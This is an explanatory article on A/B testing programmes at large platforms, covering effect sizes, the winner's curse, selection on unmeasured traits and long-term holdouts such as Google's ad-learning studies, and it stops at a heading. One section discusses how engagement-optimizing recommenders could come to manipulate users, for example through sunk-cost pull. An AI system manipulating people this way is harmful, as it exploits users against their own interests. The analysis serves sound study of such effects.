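# A/B Testing and Long-Term Holdouts as an Optimization Process Acting on Users

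## What is an A/B testing programme, and what does it optimize?

An A/B test is a randomized experiment that gives different users different versions of a product and compares how they behave. Each version, together with the users assigned to it, is called an arm. In *Online Controlled Experiments*, a set of slides from his time at Microsoft, Kohavi (2016) calls the concept trivial: the experimenter splits traffic at random between a control, typically the existing system, and a changed version called the treatment, then collects and analyses the measures of interest. Companies test website layouts, prediction algorithms, advertising and the order of screens in an app this way. An A/B testing programme is the ongoing practice of running many such tests and launching the changes that do well.

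### One test, from proposal to launch

Suppose a video app notifies users when a channel they follow posts something new. A team proposes also sending the message "3 videos are waiting for you" at 8 p.m. to anyone who has not opened the app that day. Before the test, the team writes down which measures will decide whether to launch the change. It hopes to raise retention, the share of users who are still active, or who return, after a stated time (here, on the seventh day of the test). It also names a guardrail metric, a measure that a change must not worsen beyond a set limit if it is to launch. The guardrail here is the share of users who switch notifications off, which may rise by no more than 0.10 percentage points.

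Software then assigns two million users at random, half to each arm. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a paper written largely at ByteDance, gives the usual notation. Every user i has two potential outcomes, Yᵢ(1) with the new message and Yᵢ(0) without it, and the company can observe only one of them. The company wants to estimate the average treatment effect δ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the means of Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0) over all users. Because users were assigned at random, the difference between the two arms' average outcomes is an unbiased estimate of δ.

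Suppose 40.20% of the treatment arm returns on the seventh day, against 40.00% of the control arm. Two random groups of this size would differ a little even if the message did nothing. The standard error, which measures the typical size of such chance differences, is about 0.07 points here. The 95% confidence interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) therefore runs from about 0.06 to 0.34 points. Because the whole interval is above zero, the team counts the gain as real. With 100,000 users in each arm, the interval would have run from −0.23 to 0.63, and the team could not have distinguished the same gain from noise. Zhang and colleagues compare finding small but commercially important effects to looking for a needle in a haystack. Platforms therefore want large samples and statistical corrections that reduce the noise.

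The guardrail metric is the share of users who switch notifications off, which is 1.00% in the control arm and 1.03% in the treatment arm. The interval for the increase runs from just above zero to about 0.06 percentage points, so the message almost certainly annoyed some people into opting out. It still passes, because the whole interval is below the limit of 0.10 points. This is a non-inferiority test, in which the data must rule out a worsening larger than a margin fixed beforehand. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) describes a rule of this type used by the music service Spotify. Success metrics must improve, and guardrail metrics must pass non-inferiority tests. The rule also includes checks for outright deterioration and for faults in the experiment itself, such as arms whose sizes do not match the planned split.

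Companies often apply looser rules in practice. In *Neutral Is Not Free*, Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026) look at "neutral" launches at Meta, which are changes such as software migrations that engineers want to ship without moving any user metric. Most platforms, they write, pass such a change if its confidence interval contains zero. Small, noisy tests have wide intervals that nearly always contain zero, so the rule is most lenient when the company knows least. They propose using the expected loss instead, which is the probability that the change does harm multiplied by the average size of the harm if there is any. When the estimated effect is exactly zero, the expected loss is about 0.4 times the standard error, so a standard error of 0.5% gives an expected loss of 0.2%, and one of 3% gives 1.2%. The interval rule would pass both changes. The paper's thresholds allow a launch below 0.3%,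 require human review from 0.3% to 1%, and block anything above 1%, so the first change would launch and the second would be blocked. These thresholds are weakly supported, because they were fitted to only 17 past decisions by an expert committee, three of them refusals. The method is more informative than the thresholds because a company that adopts it has to state how much expected damage to a metric it will accept in exchange for some other benefit.

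In the last step, people usually decide whether to launch the change. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a one-day workshop. They agreed that test results are only one of several inputs to a launch decision, which should also take into account costs and benefits that no aggregate metric captures. In the industrial recommender system that *AgentX* (2026) describes, software decides whether to keep the change, extend the test or discard the change. Even there, a breached guardrail normally sends the change to a human reviewer, and only severe deterioration blocks it outright.

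### From one test to a programme

Suppose the team launches the evening message. Every user now gets it, and it becomes part of the control arm in the next test. Another team tests the wording "Your 3 videos are waiting" against it, a third tests sending it at seven o'clock, and a fourth tests adding a red badge to the app's icon. Each winning change becomes part of the product that later tests try to improve. *A/B Agent* (2026), a system for automating this process, stores the history as a tree in which each node is a tested version and each edge is the change that produced it. The product that users have at any moment is at the end of one long branch.

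No one has to have designed that branch as a whole. Its limits also apply to each test separately. If ten successive launches each raise the opt-out rate by 0.03 points, each stays within the guardrail of 0.10, but together they raise the rate by 0.30 points, assuming the effects add up. Alcain and colleagues warn of this cumulative erosion, particularly where teams keep resubmitting variants until one passes by chance. Some companies watch for it with holdouts, which are groups of users who don't get launched changes for months or years.

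Platforms with over ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 A/B tests a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues. They cite more than 25,000 for the travel site Booking.com (a figure from 2020), about 100,000 for Microsoft, and "hundreds of thousands" for Meta. In *Case studies from a methodologist on an experimentation platform*, Cosgrove, who writes from inside Microsoft, confirms the company's figure, which is about 270 new tests a day, and says it covers more than 40 organizations that use the platform. In Meta's advertising business alone, thousands of tests run at the same time, according to two of its engineers, Lees and Martin Montull (2025). Zhang and colleagues write that firms such as Google, Microsoft, Meta and ByteDance conduct tens of thousands daily. That would come to millions a year, which is hard to reconcile with the yearly counts above unless it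 refers to tests in progress.

These totals overstate the number of attempts to change what users do. Microsoft tests everything from product overhauls to the smallest bug fixes, and Alcain and colleagues say that a growing share of experiments is of the neutral kind. Still, if even a tenth of 100,000 tests a year aimed to change users' behaviour, that would be 10,000 attempts.

### What the tests select for

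Teams use metrics to decide what to launch, so their choice of metrics determines the direction of the product. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, at Google, write in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that finding a metric to measure "works well" is essentially the same problem as finding a useful objective to optimize. They list this problem among the blind spots of A/B testing, along with changes in users that take months to develop. A single test can generate hundreds or even thousands of metrics, according to Microsoft's experimentation team, and somebody has to decide which of them matter.

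Companies commonly use a north-star metric, the long-run measure by which they ultimately judge changes. Participants in the workshop of Sigerson and colleagues all agreed that platforms put long-term business outcomes first and usually monitor them quarterly or yearly. A typical test lasts only three days to three months, so the dominant practice is to extrapolate from the effect it measures. *A/B Agent* combines core and guardrail metrics into a single score for each version, with weights for both kinds of metric and a penalty factor λ that sets how heavily guardrail losses count.

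An A/B testing programme therefore optimizes an estimate of long-run business success, within limits the company sets and with people who can overrule the numbers. The estimate reflects whether users would say they are better off only if some metric records it. In the invented example, the opt-out rate is a weak measure of this, because it counts people annoyed enough to look for the setting but not those who resent the message and open the app anyway.

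### Two loops

Much of what these tests compare is itself a product of optimization. A video app's feed, for example, comes from a ranking model, which scores candidate videos for each user and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. Engineers train the model on logs of past behaviour, for instance to predict which videos a user will click. This automatic training is the inner loop. The outer loop is the repeated proposing, testing and launching of changes to the product and its models.

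Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, write the pair down as a two-level problem for YouTube, where AI agents now carry out part of the outer search. The lower level is the training:

θ*(Φ) = arg min over θ of L_proxy(D; θ, Φ)

Here θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and D is the logged data. Φ is the configuration, everything that someone must choose before training starts: the training algorithm, the network architecture and the definition of the reward, which sets which user actions count as success and how much each one counts. L_proxy is the proxy loss, a measure of the model's error on the task it has been given. The "arg min" gives the weights that make this error smallest, which are written θ*(Φ) because they depend on the configuration.

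The upper level is the choice among configurations:

Φ* = arg max over Φ of M(θ*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

M is the north-star metrics that the trained model achieves with live users, G(Φ) is the system's costs under configuration Φ, such as the cost of training, and C is the ceiling on those costs. Φ* is the configuration with the best M among those that stay under the ceiling. Training can't optimize M directly because it has no usable formula connecting M to the model's weights, so the company has to show the model to users and wait for the results.

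Training at the lower level takes hours, while feedback on the north-star metrics at the upper level takes days or weeks. The YouTube team estimates that its engineers can run roughly one to ten experiments a week when they do the upper level by hand. The "arg max" is therefore an ideal. In practice, a programme tries a small number of configurations from a very large space, gets a noisy measurement of M for each and keeps the better ones.

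The reward definition belongs to Φ, so the outer loop can change what the inner loop learns to optimize. Wang and colleagues point out that a model trained only on clicks will show a lower loss than one trained on clicks and satisfaction, because clicks are easier to predict. The two losses are therefore not comparable. Offline proxies can help screen reward definitions, but the live test and the metric M determine the final choice between them.

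YouTube's ranking model uses reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the rewards its actions bring, to estimate the long-term value of each ranking rather than just predict clicks. Wang and colleagues describe their approach as independent of the type of model, and the two-level formula applies equally to a system whose inner model predicts only the next click.

### Myopic and long-horizon learning

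A myopic learner is a learning algorithm that optimizes only the immediate result of each action, while a long-horizon learner optimizes the sum of results over many steps. If r₀ is the reward now and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at later visits, the myopic learner maximizes the expected value of r₀. The long-horizon learner maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts future rewards. When γ is zero, the two objectives are the same.

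An example with invented numbers shows how much they can differ. The app can recommend either a self-contained clip or the first episode of a long series. The user will click the clip with probability 0.10, and recommending it leaves the click probability at each of the next ten visits at 0.10. The user will click the episode with probability only 0.08, but some users get drawn into the series, which raises the average click probability at each of those ten visits to 0.12 across everyone who received the recommendation, including those who ignored it. The myopic learner recommends the clip because it is more likely to get a click now. The long-horizon learner recommends the series because, without discounting, it brings 1.28 expected clicks in total (0.08 + 10 × 0.12), compared with 1.10 for the clip (0.10 + 10 × 0.10).

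The series may be good, or it may hold people through the sunk-cost fallacy, so that they keep watching because of the hours they have already put in. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) use this second case in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* to show how a system trained on engagement could come to manipulate people without anyone intending it. They argue that a longer optimization horizon gives more room for this, because no recommender can make a user addicted in a single step, but a capable one that optimizes over many steps could shift the user gradually. Maximizing the sum of future rewards creates the incentive, since those rewards depend on the user's later state. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made a well-known similar claim about algorithms that maximize clicks.

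### Four axes of manipulation

Manipulation is, roughly, covert or exploitative influence that the people affected would not endorse. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, even for manipulation between humans. Carroll and colleagues sort the existing definitions along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) without trying to settle the dispute.

Carroll and colleagues define an AI system as having an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward, or lowers the loss, that the system receives in training. A system can have an incentive without acting on it, since it may have too little data or capacity to find the rewarded behaviour. A testing programme creates a closely similar incentive, because the company keeps a notification that raises the metric by bringing people back.

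Intent is harder to define. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about a machine's inner life and does not relieve its designers of responsibility. Some philosophers make intent a condition of manipulation, but one view they cite requires only that the manipulator pursue an aim and be reckless about the means. This difference matters for the evening message because the people who wrote it wanted higher retention and may never have asked why it worked.

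Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Someone who knows about an attempt at persuasion can resist it. The recipients of the message can read it, but they have no way of knowing that its timing and wording were chosen because they brought the most people back in a test.

Carroll and colleagues discuss a counterfactual test for harm, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. It is usually hard to know how she would have fared otherwise, because people change on their own and many changes do them good. An A/B test helps because its control arm shows how similar people fare, on average, without the change being tested, but only for outcomes that the company measures. App logs seldom record lost sleep or regret. Some influence that looks manipulative may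 also be harmless or even beneficial, as with default settings on organ-donor forms, though one can object that it still bypasses a person's judgement.

Suppose the ranking model is myopic, meaning its training gives no credit for anything a user does after the next click. The company still compares many such models, over weeks, by whether users come back. Can repeatedly choosing models this way favour designs that exploit users, even though no model was trained to do so?

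## How strong is the selection?

Very few launches change a product much on their own, so a testing programme can push users towards exploitative designs only by accumulating small steps. Their total effect depends on how large the steps are, how often a change passes, and how much of each measured gain is luck.

### Effect sizes and success rates

Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) have reviewed thousands of experiments at large companies. They write in *Power Analysis is Essential* that the relative change in a metric is typically under 1% and rarely over 2% or 3%. At Airbnb, 250 tests of search ranking over a year and a half raised conversion, the share of visitors who buy, by 6% in total. The average successful test contributed 0.3%, which implies that about 20 tests, or 8%, succeeded. Gains are smaller still on the site-wide metric of a very large platform. The successful launches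 that Wang and colleagues report for YouTube's watch page each added 0.05% or 0.06%.

Most tested ideas fail. Microsoft slides by Dmitriev (2016) report that a third of the company's tested ideas helped, a third had no detectable effect and a third did harm. Kohavi's *Seven rules of thumb for web site experimenters* gives a success rate of only 10% to 20% for Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Kohavi and colleagues report a median of 10% across several organizations and calculate how many apparent successes would be false at that rate. If 100 of 1,000 tested ideas really work, and the tests detect 80 of them, then 2.5% of the 900 that do nothing (about 22) will also show a significant gain by chance. Roughly 22% of the apparent successes are then false.

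The most detailed public data come from Bing. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), an early version of *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, analysed 1,466 tests with an average of about 20 million users each. The main metric was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, as judged from their behaviour. The average measured effect was almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.063%. The paper estimates that the average idea was very slightly harmful, so launching every idea would have made Bing worse. A 1% gain on this metric was worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the company, so it looked for gains of 0.1%.

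A few of the effects were far larger than a bell curve would predict. The best test showed a gain of 1.5%, about 24 standard deviations from the average. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed and measure the fatness with a tail coefficient α. The probability of an effect larger than x falls roughly as x^(−α), so a lower α means huge effects are more common. Azevedo and colleagues put α at 1.15 for the main metric. If α is below 2, the distribution's variance is infinite. *The inequality of A/B testing*, an article in a marketing newsletter, quotes the consequence from a later version of the paper: the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains.

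If the tails are fat enough that 20 ideas in 1,000 account for three-quarters of the movement, a reviewer could examine those 20 by hand and ask how each one works. But for Bing's two long-run metrics of user engagement, the estimated α was about 4, which suggests that progress on them comes from many small gains that nobody would single out for review. Retention is more like these long-run metrics than like success in a search.

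### The winner's curse

The gains companies report for their launches are too high on average, because they use the same noisy measurements to choose launches and to report the gains. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes the winners at technology companies as a mixture of good features and features that tested well by luck.

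In an extreme case from marketing research, Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported in 2023 that rounding the corners of buttons and other web page elements raised clicks by 55% in a test with 919 visits. When Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three commercial sites with over seven million users, their pooled estimate was 0.21%, which they could not distinguish from zero. A test with 919 visits can detect only very large effects, so a small effect reaches significance only when chance inflates the estimate. If the true gain were 2%, a significant result from a test of that size would exaggerate it about 28 times on average.

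The bias is smaller on large platforms because their tests are less noisy. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, explain that the bias grows with the noise and the launch threshold, and shrinks as the true effect grows. But it does not average out when a company adds up its launches, since every launch passed the same filter. Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, studied how to estimate the bias in the total effect of all launched features at Airbnb. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), a paper from Amazon, shows that adding up the measured effects can greatly overstate what a product group has achieved and so distort how the company allocates resources among groups.

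The usual correction is to shrink each estimate towards the average of all tests, by an amount that depends on how noisy the estimate is. *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse” arising from selection*, a blog post written in response to Airbnb's work, recommends a statistical model that does this. The model treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the tests together. The same reasoning can be used to calculate how far a programme really moves a product.

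### A thousand tests, worked through

Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests of changes meant to raise retention. The true relative effects follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation τ = 0.05%. The standard error of each test is also s = 0.05%. If 40% of users normally return, this precision requires about 12 million users in each arm, so only the largest platforms can reach it. The company launches a change when its measured effect exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 0.098%.

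A measured effect is the true effect plus chance error, and their variances add, so the standard deviation of the measured effects is √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.071%. The launch threshold is 1.39 of these standard deviations above zero. 8.3% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so about 83 changes launch.

The 83 launched changes have an average measured effect of 0.130%. Half of the variance in the measurements is real and half is noise, so the best estimate of a change's true effect is half its measured effect. That makes the launched changes worth about 0.065% each, or 5.4% in total, which would raise retention from 40% to about 42.2%. Adding up the test results instead would give 10.8%, twice the real gain.

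The filter excludes harmful changes well, but it is wasteful. Only three or four of the 83 launched changes lower retention. About 500 of the 1,000 candidates truly raise it, at least slightly, but the company launches fewer than a fifth of those. If it launched everything with a positive measured effect, the total gain would be about 14%, from 500 launches, so strict thresholds slow the selection down. Azevedo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for Bing, finding that a company with no launch costs should accept results far short of statistical significance.

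Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, derive an exact formula for the value of a test when true effects follow a bell curve. For a fixed launch threshold c, the expected gain per test is

G = [τ² / √(τ² + s²)] × φ(c / √(τ² + s²))

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The result is very sensitive to τ, the spread of the true effects. If τ falls by half, to 0.025%, and the tests stay as noisy as before, the total gain from 1,000 tests drops from 5.4% to about 1%.

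The example's ratio of signal to noise is close to that of Bing's main metric, where the true effects had a standard deviation of roughly 0.018% and the typical standard error was 0.022%. Azevedo and colleagues calculate that testing 1,000 Bing ideas with perfect information would bring a total gain of 6%. The example overstates the signal in long-run metrics. On one of Bing's two long-run metrics, the standard deviation of the measured effects and the average standard error were both 0.158%. On the other, the spread was slightly below the average error, so almost all of the variation in both was noise. For this reason, Bing's engineers based most launch decisions on short-run metrics, even though they considered the long-run ones more important. Kohavi models the effects of Bing's tests on sessions per user, another measure of whether people come back, as having a standard deviation of 0.25%.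 That is hard to reconcile with the two long-run metrics, where the measured spread is smaller even with the noise included.

### A trait that nobody measures

Now suppose that each change also affects how much pressure users feel to check the app. No metric records this pressure, so it doesn't influence which changes launch. Suppose also that the effects on pressure have a mean of zero, a standard deviation of one unit, and a correlation of 0.2 with the true effects on retention. This correlation is weak, with the effects on retention explaining only 4% of the variation in the effects on pressure.

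On average, the launched changes have a true effect on retention 1.3 standard deviations above the mean (0.065% divided by 0.05%). With a correlation of 0.2, their average effect on pressure is 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.26 units above the mean, for an expected total of about 22 units over 83 launches.

Each launched change also moves pressure up or down for reasons unrelated to retention. These movements partly cancel, typically leaving a net movement of about 9 units, the square root of the 83 launches. Pressure is therefore likely to rise by 22 units, give or take 9, and the probability that it rises at all is about 99%. Nobody decided to raise it, and the rise would not have been noticeable in any single launch, because the expected rise per launch is a quarter of the usual variation between changes.

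Animal breeders have long known this effect. A farmer who breeds only from the heaviest hens will also change the size of their eggs if the two traits share genetic causes. The breeder's equation gives the response to selection as R = h²S. S is the selection differential, the amount by which the selected animals exceed the average, and h² is the heritability, the share of the variation that they pass on. In the example S is 0.130%, the average measured effect of the launched changes, and the share of variation that is real, 0.5, takes the place of heritability. R is then 0.065%, as before. For a second trait T that nobody selects on, the response per launch is

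R_T = [ρ σ_T τ / (τ² + s²)] × S

where ρ is the correlation between the two true effects and σ_T is the standard deviation of the effects on T. With ρ = 0.2 and σ_T = 1, this again comes to 0.26.

The breeder's equation assumes straight-line relationships between traits. The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, does not. Let w be 1 for a change that launches and 0 for one that fails. The selection part of the equation is then

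(mean T of launched changes) − (mean T of all tested changes) = Cov(w, T) / (mean of w)

This is true by arithmetic for any set of changes, regardless of the shape of the distribution or the reasons for launching. An unmeasured trait shifts whenever it covaries with being launched. The full equation has a second term for any difference between a trait's value at selection and its value afterwards. That term would apply here if a change affected users differently after launch than during its test. The equations give the shift in an average, but unlike in breeding, launched changes accumulate in the same product, so the shift per launch has to be multiplied by the number of launches.

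The table gives the expected shift in pressure for several correlations, in the same units.

| Correlation with the retention effect | Shift after 1,000 tests | Shift after 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +22 | +216 |
| 0.05 | +5 | +54 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −22 | −216 |
| Typical random drift | ±9 | ±29 |

At a correlation of zero, the product's pressure on users still changes by about 9 units per 1,000 tests, but it is as likely to fall as to rise. At a negative correlation, the launch rule that worries critics protects users, because changes that pressure people tend to drive them away and therefore fail the test. The evidence on the sign of the correlation in real products is mixed.

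Selection grows in proportion to the number of launches, while drift grows only with the square root of that number. The effect of a 0.05 correlation is hard to distinguish from drift after 1,000 tests but clearly larger than drift after 10,000. A large platform can therefore act on relationships too weak for any of its employees to notice.

A rise of 22 units can still be small in absolute terms. If a typical change moves pressure by 0.05%, as it does retention, 22 units amount to a rise of 1.1%. If a typical change moves pressure by 0.5%, the rise is 11%. Some behaviour responds much more readily than retention. The measured effects on one of Bing's short-run metrics had a standard deviation of 0.6%, about seven times that of one of its long-run metrics. Small changes in retention could therefore come with much larger changes in a trait that is easy to move.

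### How much information a launch decision carries

Information theory offers another way to measure the strength of selection. The information in a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is at most

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At a launch rate of 8.3%, this is about 0.41 bits per decision, so a thousand decisions carry about 410 bits, roughly the content of a 50-character line of text. Much of that reflects chance error in the tests. In the worked example, a launch decision gives only about 0.13 bits of information about the true effect of the change.

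The inner loop receives far more information. A ranking model that learns to predict clicks is trained on whether users clicked each video they were shown. If users click 10% of the time, each example carries up to 0.47 bits, slightly more than a launch decision. A million logged examples therefore carry up to 470,000 bits, compared with the 410 bits from 1,000 tests, and a large platform logs a million examples very quickly. Gradient training, the usual method, also calculates from each batch of examples which way to adjust every weight in the model. A failed A/B test gives no such direction, so engineers have to think of another proposal themselves.

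On this count, accept-or-reject decisions alone could not build an elaborate scheme for exploiting users, because 410 bits can settle at most 410 evenly balanced yes-or-no questions about a product's design. But the candidates already contain much information before testing. The person who wrote the hypothetical evening message chose its wording, hour and audience based on a theory of why people would return. Biological mutation is not guided by any such theory, and a random edit to an app's code would almost always break the app. The test only selects among designs that people have already made coherent.

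By one measure, these theories are poor. Azevedo and colleagues report that Bing's engineers could hardly predict which ideas would work, and that the average idea had a slightly negative value. Even so, slightly better proposals would matter. If the average true effect in the worked example were 0.01% instead of zero, the total gain would rise from 5.4% to about 7.6%. Engineers can also learn from the measured size of an effect and from hundreds of secondary metrics, which contain more information than the decision to launch.

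Companies also learn from each other. Kohavi advises following the "taillights" of competitors that test carefully, because a feature that has survived their tests is more likely to succeed. He says other search engines tend to test and launch the improvements that Bing introduces. A design that wins at one company thus becomes a candidate at the next, so the selection on it combines tests from both companies.

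The engineers' theories can affect unmeasured traits more than the launch decisions do. The calculation above assumed that the average candidate leaves pressure unchanged. Suppose instead that the engineers believe urgency brings people back, and that their average proposal raises pressure by 0.3 units. The 83 launches would then add about 25 units even if pressure had no correlation with retention. The bias would come from the engineers' proposals, and the tests would fail to remove it.

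### Where the calculation breaks down

Under the same assumptions, ten thousand tests would raise retention by 54%, from 40% of users to nearly 62%. A large platform could run that many behavioural tests in a year, and a second year at the same rate would bring retention close to 100%. No mature product improves this fast, so at least one of the assumptions must fail at that scale.

The implausibly large gain most likely comes from assuming that effects add up. Azevedo and colleagues make the same assumption and call it a simplification, since innovations can reinforce or replace one another. For example, a second notification brings back some of the same people as the first. Gains also become harder to find as a product matures. This shrinks the spread of true effects and, as shown above, shrinks the total gain even faster. If the spread were halved, 10,000 tests would raise retention by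 about 10%, which is more believable. At a correlation of 0.2, the unmeasured trait would still shift by about 77 units, compared with a drift of 20. The direction of the shift is therefore much less sensitive to the assumptions than the size of the gain is.

The correlation is the weakest part of the estimate because the value of 0.2 is invented. A company can't estimate the real value without measuring the trait in at least a sample of its tests. The correlation may also change over time. Early in a product's life, there may be many ways to raise retention that users welcome, such as faster loading and better search. Once a company has used these up, more of the remaining gains may come from pressure, which would raise the correlation. It could also fall if users grew tired of the pressure and left, but a two-week test would miss users who leave in the third month.

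## How are slow effects on users measured?

Most A/B tests end before users have adjusted to a change. Most experiments run for two weeks or less, according to a 2019 paper covering 13 organizations, cited by Sigerson and colleagues. Users' behavior after several months depends partly on user learning, a lasting change in behavior caused by past exposure to a design. Companies measure user learning with tests that run for months and with holdouts. The best published examples concern advertising, because a company can vary the number of ads precisely and knows how much each one earns.

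### Why two weeks can mislead

A new design can attract attention simply because it is new. When Pinterest tested badges, the number of daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. A team that stopped the test early would have overestimated the lasting effect almost threefold.

Habit can have the opposite effect, because people used to the old version need time to discover what they can do with the new one. Statisticians call this a primacy effect. Some gains grow with time. YouTube made the recommendations on its home page more varied, and the number of users who watched at least one video a day was still rising relative to the control arm after four months.

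Annoyance also builds up slowly. When Bing deliberately showed some users worse search results, they searched more because they needed more attempts per task, but they gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often. In *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) cite this as a change that would look successful in a short test because it raises the search engine's share of queries.

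Finally, people learn what to ignore. Someone who has clicked several useless ads stops looking where ads appear. Google's researchers call this ads blindness. They use "ads sightedness" for the reverse, in which good ads make people increasingly willing to click.

The faster these changes happen, the more of them a short test can detect. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect starts at zero and follows an exponential curve, the share reached after t days is 1 − 2^(−t/30), which is 28% on day 14 and 88% on day 90. A two-week test that averages over all its days would measure about 15% of the final effect.

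The participants were less worried about effects that change direction because they considered them rare. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months. But two months is short for some effects, and the participants named exceptions that matter for exploitative designs, including changes to content quality and games that get more money from players until they leave. They also conceded that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time.

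### Long tests and holdouts

The simplest way to measure slow effects is a long-running test, which keeps the arms of an ordinary A/B test in place for months. At least seven platforms have run tests of a single feature for three months or more. Airbnb's tests of pricing algorithms typically last four months.

In a single-feature holdout, the company launches the feature to everyone except a small random group, often a few percent of users or fewer, and keeps comparing that group with the rest. Statistically, this is a long-running test with groups of very unequal size. It lets the company give nearly all users the new feature without waiting for the long-term results.

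In a holdout from all launches, one group of users gets none of the changes that a team or company ships over, say, half a year. The holdout measures the combined effect of those changes, including any ways they reinforce or cancel each other. It also corrects for the winner's curse, because the company did not use the holdout's data to choose the launches.

The combined figure is hard to separate into its component effects. By the end of the half-year, users outside the holdout have had the first launches for six months and the last for a few days, so the comparison mixes effects that have had time to settle with effects that are still new. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an open problem and add that a ranking model can keep changing through its own training data even when engineers make no changes to it.

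However, a company can also use a holdout to measure outcomes other than the metrics that decided the launches. If it thought to ask, it could survey users inside and outside the holdout about how much pressure they feel to check the app. The survey might detect the combined effect of many launches even if no single test could.

### Google's method for isolating user learning

A long test by itself does not show how much users have learned. Suppose a search engine shows one group two ads per page and another group four. The second group clicks a smaller share of its ads from the first day, because the extra ads are less relevant. If the gap widens over three months, users may have learned to ignore ads, the holiday season may have changed which ads appear, or an update elsewhere in the system may have affected four-ad pages more. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang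 (2015) describe a design they developed at Google that separates learning from these other influences. They say they had found it "basically impossible" to remove the other influences by statistical modelling, because small shifts in the immediate effect could swamp the slow one.

The design has three periods, shown here with invented numbers.

1. In the pre-period, both groups see two ads per page. Both click 5.0% of the ads they see, which confirms that the random assignment worked.
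2. In the treatment period, which lasts 90 days, one group continues to see two ads while the other sees four. The second group's click rate drops to 4.0% at once and to 3.7% by the end.
3. In the post-period, both groups see two ads again. The first group clicks 5.0% of them and the second 4.7%.

During the post-period the two groups see the same kind of page on the same days, so seasonal changes and software updates affect both alike. The remaining difference of 0.3 percentage points must come from user learning during the previous 90 days.

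The same comparison can also show that users learned little. In a Spotify experiment, personalized podcast recommendations had large effects on listening while the experiment lasted. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports that these effects shrank quickly afterwards and in some cases disappeared. The recommendations had changed what people played without changing what they looked for by themselves.

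With a post-period, the company learns nothing about slow effects until the treatment ends. Google's researchers therefore added a second experiment, called cookie-cookie-day. A cookie is a small file that lets a website recognize a browser, and Google used cookies to stand for users. One fixed group gets four ads every day. Each day the software also draws a fresh random group from a large pool that normally gets two ads, and shows it four ads for that day only.

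On day 90, both groups see four ads. The fixed group has seen them for three months, while the fresh group has formed its habits on two-ad pages. If the fresh group clicks 4.0% and the fixed group 3.7%, the difference is again 0.3 points of learning, and Google did not have to wait for a post-period. In the notation of Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, the learning after t days is

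δ(t) = T₀ᵗ − Tₜᵗ

where T is the average outcome in a treated group, the superscript is the day of measurement and the subscript is the day on which that group first got the treatment.

Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to Google's ads system this way. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, and one learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. These are group averages and do not show how any one person changed.

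Some later methods don't need the special design. For example, a difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the gap between treatment and control on day zero from the gap on day t. This removes seasonal changes that affect both arms equally, but it counts every later change in the gap as learning, including the shifts in the immediate effect that led Google's researchers to abandon modelling.

### From ad quality to fewer ads

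Each of these studies took about three months, which was too slow for everyday decisions. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore built a model that uses measures from a short test to predict the eventual change in users' willingness to click. The predictors that mattered were measures of the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked, based on how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they linked to were. Google used the model, a simple case of a surrogate index, to judge short experiments by their predicted long-run effect.

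The model was based on very little data, since each long study supplied only one data point. The researchers chose a simple, interpretable form partly to avoid overfitting. They also left out changes to the user interface, whose effects they found much harder to predict. This omission matters for questions about manipulation, because a model that predicts how people react to irrelevant ads may not help predict how they react to, say, a layout that makes ads look like search results.

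Google used the findings to change its ad auction in 2011, so that the choice of which ads appear accounted for the long-run effect of showing a given ad. After experiments on phones in 2013, it also reduced the number of ads in mobile search by about 50% over two years, through a series of launches. The researchers estimated that users' response would more than make up for the lost revenue in the long run.

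Google rolled out one of those launches over ten weeks, to another 10% of traffic each week, and kept a holdout. Click rates in each weekly group rose immediately because the remaining ads were better, then kept rising. Because the earlier groups had used the new version for longer, Google could compare the groups to measure how much users had learned.

### Had Google been showing too many ads?

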